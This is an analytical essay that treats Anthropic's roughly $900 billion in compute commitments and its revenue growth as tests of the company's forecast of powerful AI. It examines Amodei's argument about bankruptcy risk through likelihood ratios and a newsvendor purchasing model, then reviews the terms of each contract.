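# Anthropic's compute commitments and revenue growth as tests of its own AI timeline

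## Anthropic's forecast and what a financial test of it can show

Anthropic develops the Claude AI models and sells access to them. Its leaders have publicly forecast that "powerful AI", meaning AI that outperforms top human experts in most fields and works on its own, is likely to arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put the company's contracts for computing capacity at roughly $800 billion in October 2026. A November amendment to Anthropic's stock market prospectus brought the total to about $900 billion. Annualized revenue grew from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $81 billion at the end of October 2026.

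Forecasts about AI are hard to check before their date comes, and people tend to argue about them using benchmark scores and impressions. Contracts and sales seem like stronger evidence. They might show whether Anthropic's leaders believe the company's forecast, and perhaps whether it is coming true. How much they can show depends on exactly what Anthropic forecast, what its money buys, and what else could explain the same figures.

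### The definition and the dates

The definition comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published in October 2024. Amodei described a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming and mathematics. It can use everything a person working at a computer can use, and can complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification where a good employee would. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware used to train the model can later run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei summarized this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He repeated the definition unchanged in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026.

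The company's own version is a little easier to meet than the 2024 essay's. In its March 2025 submission to the White House on a national AI plan, Anthropic (2025) listed four properties: intellect at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners, use of all the usual digital interfaces, long autonomous work, and control of physical equipment. The list omits the essay's criteria for copies and speed, and the submission implies them only through the phrase about a country of geniuses. One slow, expensive system could have all four properties and still fall well short of the essay's description. This difference matters for a financial test because running many copies takes far more hardware than running one.

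In its announcement of the submission, Anthropic wrote that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In the submission itself, it wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". A later arrival would contradict the announcement but not this statement, which gives only an earliest date. The submission does contain one unqualified prediction, that powerful AI will be built during the current US administration, which ends in January 2029. People quote this prediction much less often.

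Amodei's personal statements cover a still wider range of dates. In his January 2026 essay, he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away but could also be considerably further out. Fortune (2026) reported the nearer possibility, while Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described a "strong belief" that the world would face a country of geniuses within a year or two.

The fullest statement came a month later, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Amodei for numbers in *We are near the end of the exponential*. Amodei put 90% on arrival within ten years, and later in the conversation 95% or 99%. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, maybe one to three. When Patel read him the company's date of late 2026 or early 2027, Amodei did not withdraw it, but called 2026, maybe 2027, a hunch and said he would not be surprised to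 be off by a year or two.

If Amodei's even chance of arrival within one to three years of February 2026 is taken literally, the midpoint of his expectations falls between early 2028 and early 2029. The company's window is then at the early end of what its chief executive thinks likely. He may not have meant the numbers so exactly, since in the same interview he said he had very high conviction that it would happen within a few years. Even so, it would be a misreading to treat early 2027 as a date he is sure of.

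The latest restatement that gives a timeframe appears to be from June 2026. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) called powerful AI likely if the scaling laws, the regularities by which models improve as computing power grows, hold for "only a year or two longer". That points to somewhere between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The horizon in January was also a year or two. Five months is too short, and "a year or two" too imprecise, to conclude much from this, but a horizon that stayed the same for several years would count against the forecast.

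In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. He argued for slowing down, and thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger. In *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, ABC News (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. By November, Amodei (2026) described AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain".

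In that November essay, Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay is at least six weeks and that Amodei tied it to better security and alignment, not to any specific incident.

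December 2026 therefore falls within the forecast window, which closes around spring 2027 according to the announcement's wording. A model that starts pretraining in January is unlikely to be finished and tested by then. If the forecast comes true on time, it will probably be through a model Anthropic has already trained or another company's model, since the forecast doesn't require the system to be Claude. The six-week delay makes the forecast only slightly harder to score, but if the industry took up Amodei's proposal and slowed by a year or two, the date could pass without anyone learning whether the technology would have been ready.

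### Compute, gigawatts and lead time

Compute means the chips, data centers and electricity that AI companies use to train models and run them for customers. Anthropic uses Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs. Google and Amazon design their chips mainly for their own data centers, while Nvidia sells its GPUs to the whole industry.

Training produces a new model, while serving, or inference, means running a finished model to answer customers' requests. Much of the same hardware can do either job. In the Patel interview, Amodei explained that the company has to fix its total capacity well ahead of time, and demand then largely determines the split, which he put at half and half for illustration. If customers want less than expected, the spare chips go to research, and if they want more, research gets fewer. A contract for capacity therefore does not show what the buyer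 expected. Leaders who expect a country of geniuses would sign it, but so might leaders who only expect more programmers to pay for the existing Claude.

Companies usually state the size of these deals in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power. Chips differ from maker to maker and from year to year, whereas the power supply of a site is a single number, and often the hardest part to get. Some figures give the scale:

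- By the account in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investment site's reconstruction from public records, Anthropic rents a facility in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and 300 megawatts of capacity. A full gigawatt of similar hardware would come to some 730,000 chips.
- Amodei told Patel that a gigawatt costs on the order of $10 billion to $15 billion a year.
- In its 2025 submission Anthropic projected that by 2027 the training of a single frontier model would need about five gigawatts. At Amodei's price, a year's use of that much capacity would cost $50 billion to $75 billion.
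- Anthropic also asked the government to aim for 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by 2027. Covarrubias (2025), in *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, put that at about 4% of the capacity of the US grid, which makes one gigawatt a little under a tenth of a percent.

Data center capacity must be reserved before it can be used, and Amodei put this lead time at a year or two. One of Anthropic's deals fits that estimate. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for multiple gigawatts of TPU capacity, which it expected to come online starting in 2027.

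Companies contract for compute a year or more before they need it, so a contract is evidence of what the buyer expected its needs to be when it signed. Anthropic decided on much of the capacity it is running in December 2026 during 2024 and 2025, before it had most of its present revenue. The April agreement reflects its expectations for 2027 and later, when the forecast window will already be closing or closed. The lead time also makes it dangerous for a company if powerful AI, or the revenue expected from it, arrives later than the date for which it bought capacity. Amodei argues that a company that bought for the fastest case and was wrong by a single year could go bankrupt.

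### Sincerity and accuracy

Whether Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe the forecast is a separate question from whether it is accurate and powerful AI will arrive on time. People sometimes stake fortunes on sincere mistakes, so a commitment of hundreds of billions of dollars doesn't show that a company's forecast is right, though it is easy to assume so. A company could also promote a date it privately doubted, to impress investors or legislators, and turn out to be right.

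Anthropic's compute contracts are mainly evidence of whether it believes its own forecast. Anthropic risked little by asking a government to aim for 50 gigawatts, whatever its leaders believed. A binding duty to pay can be ruinous if the belief behind it is wrong, so it is better evidence of what the buyer thinks. Such a contract is still poor evidence about the technology, because signing a lease gives the buyer no new information about how fast models will improve. However, if Amodei is right that more compute reliably yields better models, buying it helps a little to make the forecast true, after the usual wait of a year or two.

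Anthropic's restraint in buying compute is weak evidence that its leaders are bluffing about their timeline. Amodei claims roughly even odds for the near date, and someone who honestly held that belief would buy heavily but leave room to be wrong. Patel argued to Amodei that anyone who really expected a country of geniuses would want the biggest data center they could get, but that reasoning applies to someone who is certain.

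The forecast's accuracy can in principle be tested directly by checking whether powerful AI has arrived by the predicted date. Amodei told Patel that if the country of geniuses existed, everyone in the room and everyone in Washington would know it, and that in February 2026 it clearly did not. He may be too confident that its arrival will be obvious. The definition has several parts, and if AI surpassed the best mathematicians well before it could run a laboratory, people could argue for a long time about whether powerful AI had arrived. Revenue is an attractive substitute because customers pay for work they find useful, whatever the system is called, but they may also pay a great deal for systems that fall far short of the definition.

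A single missed forecast would not show whether a forecaster is accurate either, because events given even odds should fail to happen about half the time. If powerful AI has not arrived by the summer of 2027, the expectation in Anthropic's announcement will have been wrong, but Amodei's range of one to three years will not end for more than another year.

Share prices are an even less direct guide to the AI timeline. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of the training delay, so investors were not rewarding a faster schedule that day.

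### How far an observation should move a belief

An observation tests a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose there were 200 AI companies, and the leaders of exactly half of them believed that powerful AI was near. Before looking at any contracts, an observer would give each company a 50% chance of having leaders who believe this. Now suppose that 60 of the 100 believing companies sign enormous compute contracts, and that 50 of the other 100 do so too, because their customers are already asking for more than they can serve. The likelihood ratio is 60 to 50, or 1.2. Of the 110 companies that signed, 60 have leaders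 who believe powerful AI is near, so a signature raises the probability of belief only slightly, from 50% to about 55%.

If instead 50 believers and only 10 of the others sign, the ratio is five. Of the 60 signers, 50 are believers, so the probability that a signer is a believer rises to about 83%. Fewer believers sign than before, but a signature is much stronger evidence because so few of the others had a reason to sign. We can't tell what the size of Anthropic's commitments shows about its beliefs without estimating how likely a company with the same customers but no view about powerful AI would have been to sign them.

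The result also depends on the starting probability. A skeptic who began at 20% would end at about 56% after evidence with a likelihood ratio of five, and at 23% after evidence with a ratio of 1.2.

Observations with small likelihood ratios can add up to stronger evidence if they are independent. Ten such observations, each with a ratio of 1.2, have a combined ratio of about 6.2, which would raise a probability of 50% to 86%. Anthropic's contracts are not independent, because the same few people signed them within a short time, looking at the same customers and sales figures. Whatever explains one contract, whether belief in the forecast or a backlog of orders, probably explains most of the others, so the tenth contract adds much less evidence than the first.

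Each claim also needs its own ratio. A contract that only a believer would sign might have a ratio of five for sincerity but close to one for accuracy, if leaders who are wrong about the date would sign it as readily as leaders who are right.

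## Amodei's argument about buying compute for a date that may slip

In February 2026 Patel asked Amodei how a company that expected powerful AI within one to three years could also pride itself on buying compute more responsibly than its competitors. Amodei replied that "it actually all fits together". He was fairly sure of the technology but much less sure when customers would pay for it, and Anthropic had to order compute before it knew.

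### The premises

Amodei made the argument in pieces over several minutes. Put in order, it runs:

1. Anthropic has to choose its capacity for 2027 in early 2026, because of the lead time of a year or two.
2. Revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9 billion or $10 billion in 2025. Two more such years would bring annualized revenue to $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027.
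3. A buyer who trusted that curve could order $1 trillion of compute a year, starting at the end of 2027. Amodei put the whole obligation at $5 trillion, since the payments would run for five years.
4. Revenue could fall short of the curve even if powerful AI came on time, because businesses and regulators need time to put a new technology to use.
5. The payments would not shrink along with the revenue, and no hedge could cover a gap of that size.

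Amodei concluded that Anthropic should buy enough compute to support hundreds of billions of dollars of revenue, not trillions, and accept the risk of having more customers than it could serve.

Amodei described several ways revenue could fall short of projected growth, and said any of them would bankrupt a company that had bought enough compute for $1 trillion in revenue. Some would be worse than others. The table starts from revenue of $10 billion at the beginning of 2026 and shows how much would remain in each case, in billions of dollars a year, after paying for compute but before other costs.

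| Path | Annualized revenue, end of 2027 | Left after $1 trillion a year of compute | Left after $500 billion a year of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold growth | 1,000 | 0 | +500 |
| Slightly slower growth | 800 | −200 | +300 |
| Fivefold growth | 250 | −750 | −250 |
| Tenfold growth, a year late | 100 | −900 | −400 |

Revenue of $800 billion would ruin only a company that spends a dollar on compute for every dollar of revenue it expects. Amodei himself doesn't plan that way. Later in the interview, he assumed that $100 billion of compute would support $150 billion of revenue. Anthropic has since done better than that. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), the company took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or a little over two dollars of revenue per dollar of compute. At a ratio of two to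 one, a company expecting $1 trillion of revenue would order $500 billion of compute, and $800 billion of revenue would comfortably cover that. Fivefold growth or a year's delay would still ruin the company. The argument therefore holds for large shortfalls, but the $800 billion example makes the business look more fragile than it is.

In Amodei's last case, the technology itself is late. He said a company that had signed for $10 trillion of compute starting in mid-2027 would go bankrupt if powerful AI came in mid-2028. Slow customers could bankrupt it too, and the two delays add up, so the buyer needs both the technology and the customers to be on time. Someone who gave the technology a 50% chance of arriving on schedule, and thought it 80% likely that revenue would then follow promptly, would see only a 40% chance of having the revenue when the bills came due.

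### Patel's challenge and the limits of supply

Patel thought this caution suited someone with more moderate timelines. He said that if JPMorgan or Moderna did not want to hire the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies, or the AI company could have them do AI research. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year of compute would bring substantially more gain than $300 billion. Patel answered that it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion a year. Amodei granted that there was some gain, but returned to the risk of going bankrupt first.

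He later explained why he doubted that the gain was large. Research results improve roughly with the logarithm of the compute spent on them, so raising research from 50% to 70% of the total makes only a slightly better model. He added that he meant diminishing returns after the first $50 billion a year. Patel replied that the diminishing returns on a genius could still be quite high, and he seems to be right. Powerful AI is supposed to change the value of a great many extra researchers, so returns measured on today's models are a poor guide to it. But this doesn't help a company whose powerful AI is a year late, because the AI can't put idle chips to good use before it exists.

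Amodei also said that nobody could have supplied $10 trillion of compute for mid-2027. His own figures imply that nobody could have supplied the smaller order of $1 trillion a year either. He estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and would build 30 to 40 in 2027. At the price per gigawatt he gave Patel, $1 trillion a year pays for 67 to 100 gigawatts, more than he expected the industry to build in both years together. Even $300 billion a year would pay for at least half of the capacity he expected it to build in 2027.

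So the bankruptcy argument was not needed to rule out the purchases that made it famous. Anthropic was actually choosing between much smaller amounts, where a mistake would hurt the company but not necessarily bankrupt it. Amodei said very little about those amounts. Patel pointed out that a range of one to three years ends by 2029, and that even the slowest case would justify trillions of dollars of compute by then. Amodei answered about the industry as a whole, which on his numbers might build about 300 gigawatts in 2029. When Patel guessed that Anthropic would have 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028, costing about $100 billion a year, Amodei said only that the numbers were too small.

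### The "cone of uncertainty" and the rivals

Amodei had made much the same case two months earlier, at the New York Times DealBook Summit on December 3, 2025. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) quoted him on the "real dilemma" of investing years ahead without knowing how quickly the economic value would grow. Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* reported that inside the company, he called this problem the "cone of uncertainty". He did not know whether 2026 revenue would be $20 billion or $50 billion. Buying too little compute would send customers to competitors, and buying too much could bankrupt the company. He wanted to buy an amount the company could be confident of "even in the 10th percentile scenario", meaning one worse than nine in ten possible outcomes.

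At the same event he said that some players were "YOLOing", slang for taking reckless risks. He said that a company could overextend itself by signing so many deals that it needed to make $200 billion a year by 2027 or 2028. In February he added that some companies did not seem to have "written down the spreadsheet". He named nobody, but The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"* took the remark as a likely jab at OpenAI. In 2025 OpenAI had announced partnerships for more than 30 gigawatts, while Anthropic reportedly planned at least ten over several years.

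It is hard to say how cautious Anthropic was at the time. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) compared the company's $50 billion infrastructure plan with 2026 capital spending of $200 billion at Amazon, up to $185 billion at Alphabet and up to $135 billion at Meta. But Amazon and Alphabet build data centers for their cloud customers, including Anthropic. Amodei said Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some others but buying an amount of compute comparable to that of the biggest players.

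OpenAI answered in April 2026 with a memo to its investors, subject line "Compute is the ballgame", which Kim reported on in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI said that its compute had grown from 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to 1.9 in 2025 and that it planned to have 30 by 2030. It estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and would have 3 to 4 by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027. It argued that compute had become "a product constraint" and that OpenAI did not have to pass "the costs of short-sightedness on compute" on to its customers. Kim concluded that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, increasingly looked right and Amodei wrong.

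The memo was a sales pitch to investors, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) noted that OpenAI sent it while Anthropic was gaining ground and considering a stock market listing. The estimates of Anthropic's capacity come from a competitor, and the estimate for the end of 2027 is lower than the guess that Amodei had told Patel was too small. But OpenAI does identify the weakness in Amodei's position, which is that buying too little compute also has downsides.

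### The purchasing model

Economists call this trade-off the newsvendor problem. A newspaper seller has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The seller loses the purchase price of each unsold paper, or the profit on each sale missed because the papers ran out.

Let *c* be the cost of a unit of compute and *p* the revenue it earns if customers use it. One more unit is worth buying as long as *p*, multiplied by the chance that customers will need that unit, is greater than *c*. The best quantity is the point in the range of possible demand where

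probability that demand is no higher than the quantity = (*p* − *c*) / *p*

If $1 of compute earns $2, the right-hand side is 0.5, so the company should buy enough compute for the median of its demand forecast. When demand can take only a few values, it should buy for the lowest value that has at least a 0.5 probability of not being exceeded.

Suppose that customers will need $50 billion of a company's compute if AI catches on slowly, $150 billion if sales keep growing without powerful AI, and $500 billion if powerful AI and its revenue come on time. The company gives these cases probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The profits, in billions of dollars, are:

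| Compute bought | Demand of 50 (30%) | Demand of 150 (30%) | Demand of 500 (40%) | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +50 | +50 | +50 | 50 |
| 150 | −50 | +150 | +150 | 90 |
| 500 | −400 | −200 | +500 | 20 |

The best purchase is $150 billion, less than a third of what the company would need if powerful AI came on time, even though the company thinks on-time arrival is more likely than either of the other cases. Each dollar of compute beyond $150 billion has a 40% chance of earning $2, so it returns 80 cents on average.

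If the probability of on-time arrival were 45%, the expected return on that dollar would be 90 cents, and the best purchase would still be $150 billion. At 55% the return would be $1.10, and the company should buy the full $500 billion. That ten-point difference more than triples the order. Well below 50%, the probability hardly affects the order. A company that gave on-time arrival a 10% chance would also buy $150 billion, as long as it thought demand would probably reach that level, so companies with quite different estimates can place the same order. Amodei gives the near date even odds, which puts him almost exactly at the point where the best purchase changes, before any allowance for slow customers.

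The tipping point itself moves with the profit margin:

- If $1 of compute earns $1.50, as in Amodei's illustration for Patel, on-time arrival has to be at least 67% likely before the big order pays.
- At $2, roughly Anthropic's ratio in the second quarter of 2026, it has to be 50% likely.
- At $3 a probability of 33% is enough, and the buyer in the example should order the full $500 billion.

Two dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute is a reasonable middle figure, though the exact threshold it implies doesn't deserve much weight. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) supports a higher ratio. It reports that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.28 billion. That is nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar spent, and at that ratio a 15% chance of high demand would justify buying enough compute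 to meet it. But Anthropic also spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in those months, and without the research it would soon have had an inferior model to sell. The last dollar of a huge order would probably also earn less than the average one.

### What bankruptcy adds

The calculation so far includes the $400 billion loss but not the later earnings a company would give up if it couldn't cover that loss. Suppose the company's future is worth $1 trillion, it could survive losing $50 billion, and a loss of $200 billion or more would bankrupt it. If *q* is the probability of on-time arrival, ordering $500 billion instead of $150 billion raises expected profit by 350 × (2*q* − 1) billion dollars and adds an expected bankruptcy cost of 1,000 × (1 − *q*) billion. The two are equal when *q* is about 79%.

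A company that was 75% sure would then be right to refuse the big order, and a more valuable company should be even more cautious. Nick Patience put Anthropic's fully diluted value near $1.5 trillion on the day in November when its shares began trading. With that much to lose, the company would need to be 84% sure before placing the order. This is the best defense of Amodei against Patel, because it explains how someone could think powerful AI very probable and still not buy compute for it.

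The possibility of bankruptcy can also favor the larger order, because shareholders can't lose more than their company is worth, and suppliers and lenders absorb the rest. If the owners in the example had only $50 billion at stake, the $500 billion order would cost them $50 billion in each of the bad cases and earn them $500 billion in the good one. Their expected gain would be $170 billion, against $90 billion from the cautious order. "YOLOing" can therefore be quite rational for owners with little to lose, if they can find suppliers who will accept the company's promises.

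Amodei's own rule about the 10th percentile is a simpler way to avoid ruin. Under a literal reading, a company would buy only what customers would use in a very bad case, which is $50 billion of compute in the example. He probably meant that the company should survive such a case, since he also said that the room for error was "basically determined by my margins". When $1 of compute earns $2, a company breaks even if customers use half of what it bought. It can therefore spend twice the bad-case demand plus whatever cash it can afford to lose. With $50 billion to spare, it can spend $150 billion, which is also the amount that maximizes expected profit.

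Under this rule, a company that gets richer can buy more compute even if its views haven't changed. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand at Anthropic in October 2026. Much of the growth in its compute commitments that year may come from that money and higher sales, rather than from its leaders' greater confidence in the forecast.

### Reselling, canceling and credit

One objection to the bankruptcy argument is that a company with too much compute could rent the excess to someone else. If it can recover *s* for each unused unit, the denominator of the formula becomes *p* − *s*. In the example, the buyer who puts the chance of on-time arrival at 40% should order the full $500 billion if it expects to recover more than about 33 cents on the dollar. Using spare chips for research, as Patel suggests, has the same effect because it also gives unsold capacity some value.

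Renting out spare capacity has worked at least once. In May 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI rented all of Colossus 1, the site it had built in Memphis, to Anthropic. One analyst thought the deal could bring in $3 billion to $4 billion a year for SpaceX, xAI's parent company, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*. But xAI found a tenant because demand elsewhere was booming. Resale therefore protects a company much better against misjudging its own share of the market than against misjudging when powerful AI will arrive. If powerful AI came late for everyone, all the companies that had bought compute for it would be trying to rent it out at once, and 33 cents on the dollar might be hard to get.

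Flexible contracts are another answer. Suppose the company in the example buys $150 billion of compute outright, and a supplier offers it more at $1.50 for each dollar's worth, payable only if the company needs it. If demand reaches $500 billion, the company earns 50 cents on each dollar's worth of the extra $350 billion, or $175 billion. Expected profit rises from $90 billion to $160 billion, and the worst possible loss stays at $50 billion. A company can therefore make firm commitments for moderate demand and pay extra for the right to buy more, rather than choosing between $150 billion and $500 billion.

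Anthropic has some of this flexibility. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an investment newsletter's reading of the revised prospectus, describes costlier short-term capacity that Anthropic buys when demand exceeds its long-term supply, and SpaceX agreements that either side can end on 90 days' notice. It puts the commitments that are conditional or terminable at $213.8 billion, but not all of that sum lets Anthropic back out. Some of it depends on a supplier finding money, buildings or permits, which makes the capacity uncertain without giving Anthropic a right to cancel. SpaceX would have the most reason to end its agreements in a boom, when Anthropic would most need the chips.

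Anthropic also may not have been able to buy much more compute in February. The Decoder put its annualized revenue at $14 billion in early 2026, and few suppliers would have borrowed and built to meet commitments of hundreds of billions of dollars a year from a company with those sales. Amodei presented the restraint as a choice, but to the extent that lenders and suppliers would have imposed it anyway, it is weak evidence of what he believed.

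### The shortage of 2026

Within months, demand exceeded the range Amodei had described. Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $30 billion by early April, and by the end of October it was far above the $50 billion he had given as a high outcome for the year.

In May, Amodei told Anthropic's developer conference that the company had tried to plan for tenfold growth and "yet we saw 80x", and that this was why it had had difficulties with compute, VentureBeat reported. The 80 is an annualized rate. Revenue and usage roughly tripled in the first quarter, and four such quarters would multiply them by about 80. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, that Anthropic grew 80-fold in one quarter, greatly overstates the growth.

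In the longer quotation in CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*, Amodei says the company had planned for anything between growing "only a little" and growing tenfold. He had told Patel in February that Anthropic's compute purchases would not capture the full tenfold growth, though they would cover "pretty strong upside worlds". Amodei had therefore accepted in advance that there would be some shortage even if revenue only continued its earlier tenfold growth.

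Because of the shortage, customers faced increasingly strict usage limits on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Kim complained that Claude often went down from too much demand. Some subscribers announced that they were canceling, though they were also unhappy with Claude Code's performance, which three software bugs had degraded for several weeks from early March. After renting the Memphis site, Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits on its paid plans and stopped reducing limits at peak hours for Pro and Max subscribers.

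That eased the problem but did not end it. Patience cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said that limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. The question covered the allowances in customers' plans as well as limits caused by scarce capacity, and programmers who run Claude for hours will hit any limit sooner than people who ask a chatbot occasional questions. Still, the 25-point gap over ChatGPT is consistent with OpenAI's claim that Anthropic's caution was hurting its customers.

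Amodei had told Patel that an AI company makes a profit when it has underestimated demand and a loss when it has overestimated it. He called this a "hellish demand prediction problem". Anthropic had told investors to expect profits from 2028, but it made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026. On Amodei's theory, this means that it had bought too little compute. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter and made an operating loss of $567 million. This loss fits his theory less well, because it came from catching up with demand and not from overestimating it.

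Only part of the $5 billion is a cost of caution, because Anthropic would also have had to pay for the same capacity under long contracts. If short-term compute cost 50% more than it would have under those contracts, the company overpaid by about $1.7 billion in the quarter. Lost sales and postponed research would add to that, and could easily be larger. Even several times $1.7 billion is small beside the losses of $250 billion or $400 billion a year in Amodei's bad cases, but those losses assumed an order nobody could have filled. Anthropic might realistically have placed an order perhaps 50% larger than the one it did place in 2025, and compared with that option, its caution looks expensive in hindsight.

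A shortage does not prove that the buyer decided badly, since the buyer in the example chooses correctly and still runs short four times in ten. The spring shortage also did not test the purchase Amodei was defending in February, because that purchase was of capacity for 2027.

The shortage undermines one assumption Amodei and Patel shared, that only powerful AI would make a very large compute purchase profitable. In 2026, customers wanted more of the Claude that already existed, mostly for programming. That kind of demand can give a company good reason to order far more compute, regardless of when it expects powerful AI to arrive.

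Anthropic did order far more. Its payments stretch over almost two decades, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), so it has not bought the amount of compute Amodei said would ruin him, which was a trillion dollars' worth every year. The danger he described has still become more relevant. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, estimates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup the spending, and could struggle if demand for Claude Code is nearing saturation. Amodei had warned other companies at DealBook about needing $200 billion a year.

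He does not appear to have found a better way to forecast demand. On November 19 he told CNBC that it was difficult to predict how much compute Anthropic would need, according to a one-line report relayed by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult* (2026). Kahn notes that Anthropic owes much of the money no matter how little its customers use, while many of those customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

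## The contracts and how binding each one is

Anthropic will owe some of its roughly $900 billion in compute commitments no matter what its customers do, but it could end others with three months' notice. A contract is evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe only if leaving it would cost the company something, so the terms matter more than the headline amounts.

### Ceilings, minimums, leases and exits

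News reports use the word "commitment" for several different arrangements:

- An announced ceiling, usually worded "up to", is the most a buyer may take. By itself it obliges the buyer to nothing.
- A purchase commitment is a contractual duty to buy a stated amount. Some lapse if the supplier can't find the money or the buildings to deliver.
- A take-or-pay minimum is an amount the buyer owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic's agreements with Google and Amazon enforce the minimum with a true-up, a payment that makes up any shortfall. If Anthropic used only $80 billion of the $110 billion in services it has promised to buy from Amazon, it would owe roughly the other $30 billion as well.
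- A lease that has not begun obliges the tenant to pay rent once the owner hands over the building or the chips. Until then the tenant normally pays nothing.
- A contract that either side can cancel binds the buyer only for the notice period, however long the contract nominally lasts. If it costs $1 billion a month for three years, newspapers will report $36 billion, but with 90 days' notice the buyer never has to pay more than about $3 billion from the day it decides to leave.

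The table lists Anthropic's main deals. Most of the capacity figures come from announcements and press accounts, and most of the dollar amounts from the prospectus.

| Supplier | Agreed | Capacity | Amount | Term | What binds Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, TPU expansion | October 2025 | Over 1 GW | Tens of billions of dollars | From 2026 | A ceiling when announced |
| Microsoft, with Nvidia chips | November 2025 | Up to 1 GW | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Take-or-pay minimum |
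| US data center plan | November 2025 | 1.43 GW at five sites | $50 billion | From 2026 | A plan when announced, leases since |
| Google Cloud | March 2026 | Not stated | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Take-or-pay minimum |
| Google and Broadcom | April 2026 | About 3.5 GW | Probably the $161.2 billion of Broadcom leases | 2027 to 2031 | Leases |
| Amazon | April 2026 | Up to 5 GW | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Take-or-pay minimum |
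| SpaceX | May to October 2026 | Not stated | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

### The deals of late 2025

In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity to come online in 2026. The million-TPU maximum is hard to match to any single contract, because Google rents some TPUs to Anthropic through its cloud service and Anthropic leases others from a company that bought them with borrowed money.

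The cloud agreement has the largest minimum, $121.3 billion over a little more than seven years, according to the amended prospectus (Sean 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The version Anthropic filed a week earlier listed $114.5 billion. An earlier press report put the Google commitment at $200 billion over five years, but that figure may not cover the same agreements as the prospectus minimum (Zinner 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Anthropic has also agreed to buy more TPU capacity, from Google and other providers, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It estimates that this will cost $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on price and on how much capacity the suppliers deliver.

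In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and perhaps up to a gigawatt more. The minimum has since risen to $44.9 billion. Anthropic can end the whole agreement only if Microsoft seriously breaches it, but can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. The right to cancel could matter soon. Sean notes that Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies is running late.

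Anthropic also announced in November 2025 that it would spend $50 billion on data centers in the United States with the developer Fluidstack. The announcement itself was not binding, but by August 2026 investors had committed nearly $50 billion of debt to the project, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). About $34.5 billion was for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, and $15.2 billion was for buildings at five sites. Anthropic had to promise years of rent to attract that money, so the plan became an obligation to pay.

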